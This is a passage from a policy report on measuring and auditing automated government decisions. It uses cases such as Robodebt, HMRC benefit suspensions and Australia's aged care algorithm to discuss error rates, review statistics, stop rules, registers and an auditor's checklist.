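| False flags | Flagged people whose cases were in order ÷ all flagged people | Results of enquiries | The rate looks lower if the agency counts people who never replied as ineligible |
| Overturn rate | Decisions changed ÷ decisions challenged | Review and tribunal records | Most people with a wrong decision never challenge it |
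| Restoration time | Days from the wrong decision taking effect to the person having the service back (median and slowest tenth) | Decision and payment records | Leaving out open cases removes the longest waits |
| Time to reach a person with authority | Time from first contact to speaking with someone who can pause or change the result | Phone and chat logs, test calls | Callers who gave up are missing from the logs |
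| Opt-out use | People who chose the human route ÷ people offered it | Service records | Few people use an option they cannot find |
| Each of these by group | The same formula for each group | The same records, plus surveys | Figures for small groups are unreliable unless the agency samples extra cases |

Restoration time needs two figures, the median and the wait for the slowest tenth of cases, because either can look good by itself. Suppose an agency wrongly stops 100 people's payments. It restores 60 within a week and 25 more within a month, but 15 are still waiting after 90 days. The median is under a week, but the slowest tenth have waited over 90 days. If managers count only closed cases, the longest wait will appear to be a month at most. HMRC could report neither figure for its Child Benefit suspensions because it collected so little data on claimants' experience.

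Call centres usually record how long callers wait for someone to answer, but callers may wait much longer to reach someone who can change the result. An auditor can measure this longer wait by making test calls, or by following 50 real complaints from the first call to the official who settled them.

### Why few appeals prove little

Suppose a service makes 100,000 decisions and 2,000 of them are wrong. Of the people affected, 100 appeal and 80 win. Counting only successful appeals gives an error rate of 0.08%, but the true rate is 2%. Now suppose a second service makes only 200 mistakes, but half the people affected appeal. For simplicity, assume nobody in either service appeals a correct decision.

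| | First service | Second service |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 (2%) | 200 (0.2%) |
| Appeals | 100 | 100 |
| Successful appeals | 80 | 80 |
| Error rate visible from appeals | 0.08% | 0.08% |

The two services have identical appeal statistics, although the first makes ten times as many mistakes. The rate of errors found through appeals is the true error rate multiplied by the share of affected people who appeal and the share of those who win. For the first service, this is 2% × 5% × 80%, or 0.08%. An agency can count appeals and wins, but it cannot work out the true error rate without knowing how many people with a wrong decision did not appeal. Appeals also miss nearly all the mistakes in people's favour, since someone who receives too much money has little reason to complain.

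### Reviews of the aged care algorithm

Australia's aged care minister, Sam Rae, and his department both defended the home care algorithm by pointing out how few people had requested a review, as HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026) reported in March.

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that there had been 989 requests for those reviews since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024-25 under the old system. The increase does not prove that the algorithm is less accurate, because publicity also prompts people to request reviews. By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests. It upheld 92 decisions, changed 132, and found that 102 requests had no legal standing, while people withdrew another 215. These outcomes total 541, leaving 65 of the finalised requests unexplained.

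The overturn rate depends heavily on which cases one counts.

| The 132 changed decisions as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| Reviews that upheld or changed a decision (224) | 59% |
| All finalised reviews (606) | 22% |
| All requests (989) | 13% |
| All assessments (roughly 200,000) | 0.07% |

The first rate is the best guide to what happens when a reviewer reconsiders a decision. It leaves out the people who withdrew, some of whom may have given up. The rate rose over time. The Medical Republic had reported 24 changes in the first 181 finalised reviews, or 13%, so the department apparently changed 108 of the next 425, or 25%.

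Even 59% might understate the problem. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, a policy paper by the independent MP Chaney (2026), explains that reviewers could not set a different funding level. They could only reassess the person and enter the new answers into the same tool. A changed result therefore probably means that the first assessor recorded something wrongly or that the person's health had changed. The review would repeat any fault in the algorithm itself.

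The reviews were also slow. By 23 January 2026 the department had received 414 requests and resolved two (The Mallee, 2026). Rae had described 90 days as the maximum for a review, and the oldest request was then only 12 weeks old, so the department could have been meeting its target while almost nobody had an answer. This is a good reason to publish actual waiting times as well as the share of cases within the limit.

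### Auditing a random sample

To find the true error rate, an agency has to check decisions that nobody has challenged. In the first service above, a random audit of 1,000 cases would find about 20 errors. Allowing for chance, the true rate would plausibly be between 1.3% and 3.1%. That range is wide, but it rules out 0.08%. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many cases, so an audit of 4,000 would narrow it to about 1.6% to 2.5%.

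Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark 1% of correct decisions as errors, they will report about 30 errors instead of 20. A second auditor should check every error the first one finds and some of the cases that passed. Both should contact the person affected where they can. Leah's file was consistent throughout, so an auditor who only read it would have approved her debt.

The agency should also draw a separate sample of its most harmful decisions, such as stopped payments, because a random sample will contain few of them, just as it will contain few people from small groups.

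An audit like this would be practical for the aged care department. The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) reported that Rae expected about half a million assessments this year. Reassessing 1,000 people, at up to three hours each, would take at most 3,000 hours, or fewer than two full-time staff for a year. Clinicians would have to choose a funding level without seeing the algorithm's result. Two clinicians should assess some of the same people, because clinicians also disagree with each other, which is partly why the department removed their discretion. If the algorithm differs from clinicians no more often than they differ from each other, Rae could defend it much better with that finding than with the number of reviews.

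### Deciding in advance when to stop

An agency that has announced savings and reassigned its staff will be reluctant to switch off a faulty service, so it should write down before launch what would make it stop the service. For example, it could pause all decisions of a given type when written legal advice, even in draft, questions whether they are lawful. Australia's employment department kept unlawfully cancelling people's benefits for almost ten months after lawyers first noticed the problem.

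A stop rule for factual errors needs a sample to check and a number of errors that triggers a halt. HMRC's pilot wrongly flagged 39% of the families it investigated. Suppose HMRC had agreed to check 100 random suspensions a week during the rollout, by phone and against payroll records, and to halt if 52 or more were wrong. If the rollout's error rate had matched the pilot's, the chance of a needless halt would have been about 1 in 200 each week, or 6% over 12 weeks. At the rollout's actual error rate of 59%, the rule would have had a 94% chance of triggering a halt after the first sample, when HMRC was opening only a few hundred enquiries a week.

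HMRC could not have reached every family that quickly, and the error rate depends on how it counts those who do not answer. An agency has to use the same counting method in the pilot and the rollout, or it cannot judge both error rates against the same threshold.

The service should stop automatically when it reaches a threshold, so that nobody has to persuade the official who promised the savings. Duty managers can still stop it for problems the thresholds do not cover. The system owner should restart it only once staff have found the cause and a new sample has passed. If anyone can overrule a threshold, it should be only the head of the agency, and in writing. BTW Media, in an analysis of Robodebt, also holds agency heads responsible for deciding to stop.

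The plan also has to cover the work that continues during a halt. Halting suspensions is easy because people go on being paid, but halting automated decisions on applications is harder because officials have to make them instead. Suppose software decides 4,000 applications a week, approving 3,400 and refusing 600, and each would take an official 20 minutes. Replacing the software would take about 1,333 hours a week, or 36 full-time staff. If the fault affects only refusals, the agency can leave approvals running and needs 200 hours a week, or five or six staff. An agency should build the software so that it can switch off refusals separately, and practise a halt once a year to find out whether those staff still know how to do the work.

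### Auditors and ombudsmen

Internal measures depend on the agency's honesty, so someone outside it has to check them. Little direct evidence shows that outside checks reduce errors in automated services. The best comparison may be an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, which the economist Benjamin Olken published in 2007. Telling villages that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, when the usual chance was 4%, cut the share of spending that was missing by about eight percentage points. Software errors seldom involve theft, but officials who expect an auditor to draw a random sample may also take more care.

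National auditors and ombudsmen can demand documents that journalists and claimants never see, but they choose only a few subjects each year and often arrive late. The Australian national auditor (ANAO) has so far listed an audit of the aged care assessment system only as a possibility. The employment department (DEWR) paused its unlawful cancellations 13 months before the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on them. After the report, the department accepted every recommendation. *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* describes a legal review of the department's decisions and an independent review of the IT system. The Ombudsman probably did more to support repairs and future testing than to stop the original error.

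Governments can also decline to follow the advice. The government accepted six of the ten recommendations in the Ombudsman's aged care report, according to The Weekly Times. Rae said the department had accepted the others "at least in principle", but he did not adopt the general override. By then, Parliament had passed his narrower route for complex cases. Months of pressure from the Senate encouraged that change, and the investigation may have too.

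Accepting or even completing a recommendation is also weak evidence that the service has improved. BTW Media notes that the status "implemented" shows only that an action was completed, so an auditor should return a year later and measure the error rate and restoration time again. Auditors also need the raw data. The Ombudsman cleared Robodebt in 2017 after an official misled the office, and a random sample of debts would have been harder to explain away.

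### Public registers

A register lets outsiders see which systems exist. The UK's transparency standard has been mandatory for central government departments since 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register had held only 33 records that January. The number has grown since, but measuring compliance would also require a list of the tools departments should have recorded. UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, a private member's bill that would have put transparency standards and impact assessments into law, had reached the House of Commons by September 2025 but had not become an Act.

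Australia's information regulator tried a more useful test by searching 23 agencies' websites as a member of the public might. Only four disclosed automated decisions, and none had published a policy on them, according to OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Outside sources suggested that two more were probably automating decisions without disclosing it. The regulator could not tell whether the other 17 did, and it did not ask them. The disclosure rate among agencies that automate decisions could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if all 23 do, to 67%, if only those six do.

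The regulator also found 64 statutes that authorise automation, while the Attorney-General's Department had counted 46 a year earlier. If two parts of the same government get such different totals, a claimant has little chance of finding out which law applies. Even a complete register would contain only what agencies choose to write. For example, HMRC could truthfully have recorded that a member of staff suspended every payment.

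### Impact assessments under Article 27

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk AI systems. The assessment must describe how the body will use the system and how often, which people it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI products, but does not need its approval.

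Nobody can yet measure what this duty under Article 27 achieves, because the EU has postponed it, along with other high-risk rules, to December 2027. The Act's original text also gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply, so an older benefits system might go without an assessment for years.

Forecasts of harm are useful only if someone later compares them with what happened. HMRC assessed its scheme's effect on equality and expected only a small burden for eligible families. An agency could state each forecast as a number, such as "fewer than 2% of eligible families will lose a payment", and the system owner could compare it with the results after three months.

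### Australia's 2026 bill

Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating decisions, tell people when software was involved and explain the result. For high-risk decisions, an official would have to be able to override the software. The bill would also create a public register and give the Commonwealth Ombudsman power to audit systems. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments. That would be hard to reconcile with the government's plans for disability support.

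The government prefers to write its own framework. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, who said consultations were continuing to make sure the framework was "appropriate, effective, and durable". There is a reasonable case for care. One set of rules has to suit dozens of statutes and decisions as different as a medical rebate and a visa cancellation. If every calculator needed a long assessment, officials would soon fill in the forms without thinking.

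But the spokesperson did not identify a fault in Chaney's bill, which already reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. The public consultation ended on 15 January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Further delay is a problem because agencies are still automating. The government could now pass the duties to notify and explain, and settle the harder questions later.

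OPAX lists no vote on the bill so far, and the bill is unlikely to pass without government support. Even if it passed, the Ombudsman would have to insist on random audits and restoration times, because Chaney's policy paper calls for regular monitoring and testing without specifying what to measure.

### A checklist for auditors

An auditor can apply this checklist to any service that refuses, reduces or stops something people depend on. The numbers are suggestions, and a riskier service needs stricter ones. A written policy counts as a pass on an item only if the auditor can see that staff follow it.

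| Question | Evidence that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Is the automation lawful? | Legal advice links every rule that can harm someone to a section of the current law |
| Does someone answer for the system? | A named official approved the latest change in writing and has the power and budget to switch the system off |
| Can the agency reconstruct a decision? | For 20 decisions the auditor picks at random, staff produce the data, rule version, reasons and letter within a day |
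| Do reviewers really review? | They catch planted errors at the rate the agency set before launch, and a second check supports most of their overrides |
| Do people understand their notices? | At least eight of ten recent recipients can name the fact the agency relied on and explain how to correct it |
| Can people reach someone with authority? | In at least 18 of 20 test calls about lost income, the first person to answer can pause the decision |
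| Does the human route work? | Test applicants can apply by phone and in person, and wait no longer than people whose cases the software refers |
| Can the agency undo a faulty rule? | Staff rerun one past month, list everyone affected and show how they would repay them without a claim |
| How long do people wait for repair? | The agency publishes the median and the slowest tenth, with open cases included |
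| Does the service work in unusual cases? | Test results cover the hard cases that front-line staff listed, with enough real cases from each group at risk |
| How often is the service wrong? | People outside the team audited a random sample within the past year, and the agency published the error rate with its range |
| Will the agency stop a faulty service? | The thresholds date from before launch, and staff have practised working without the software |
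| Can the public see how it works? | The register entry matches what the auditor observed, including what the human reviewer does |
| Did earlier findings change anything? | For each past recommendation, the agency can show a measured improvement |
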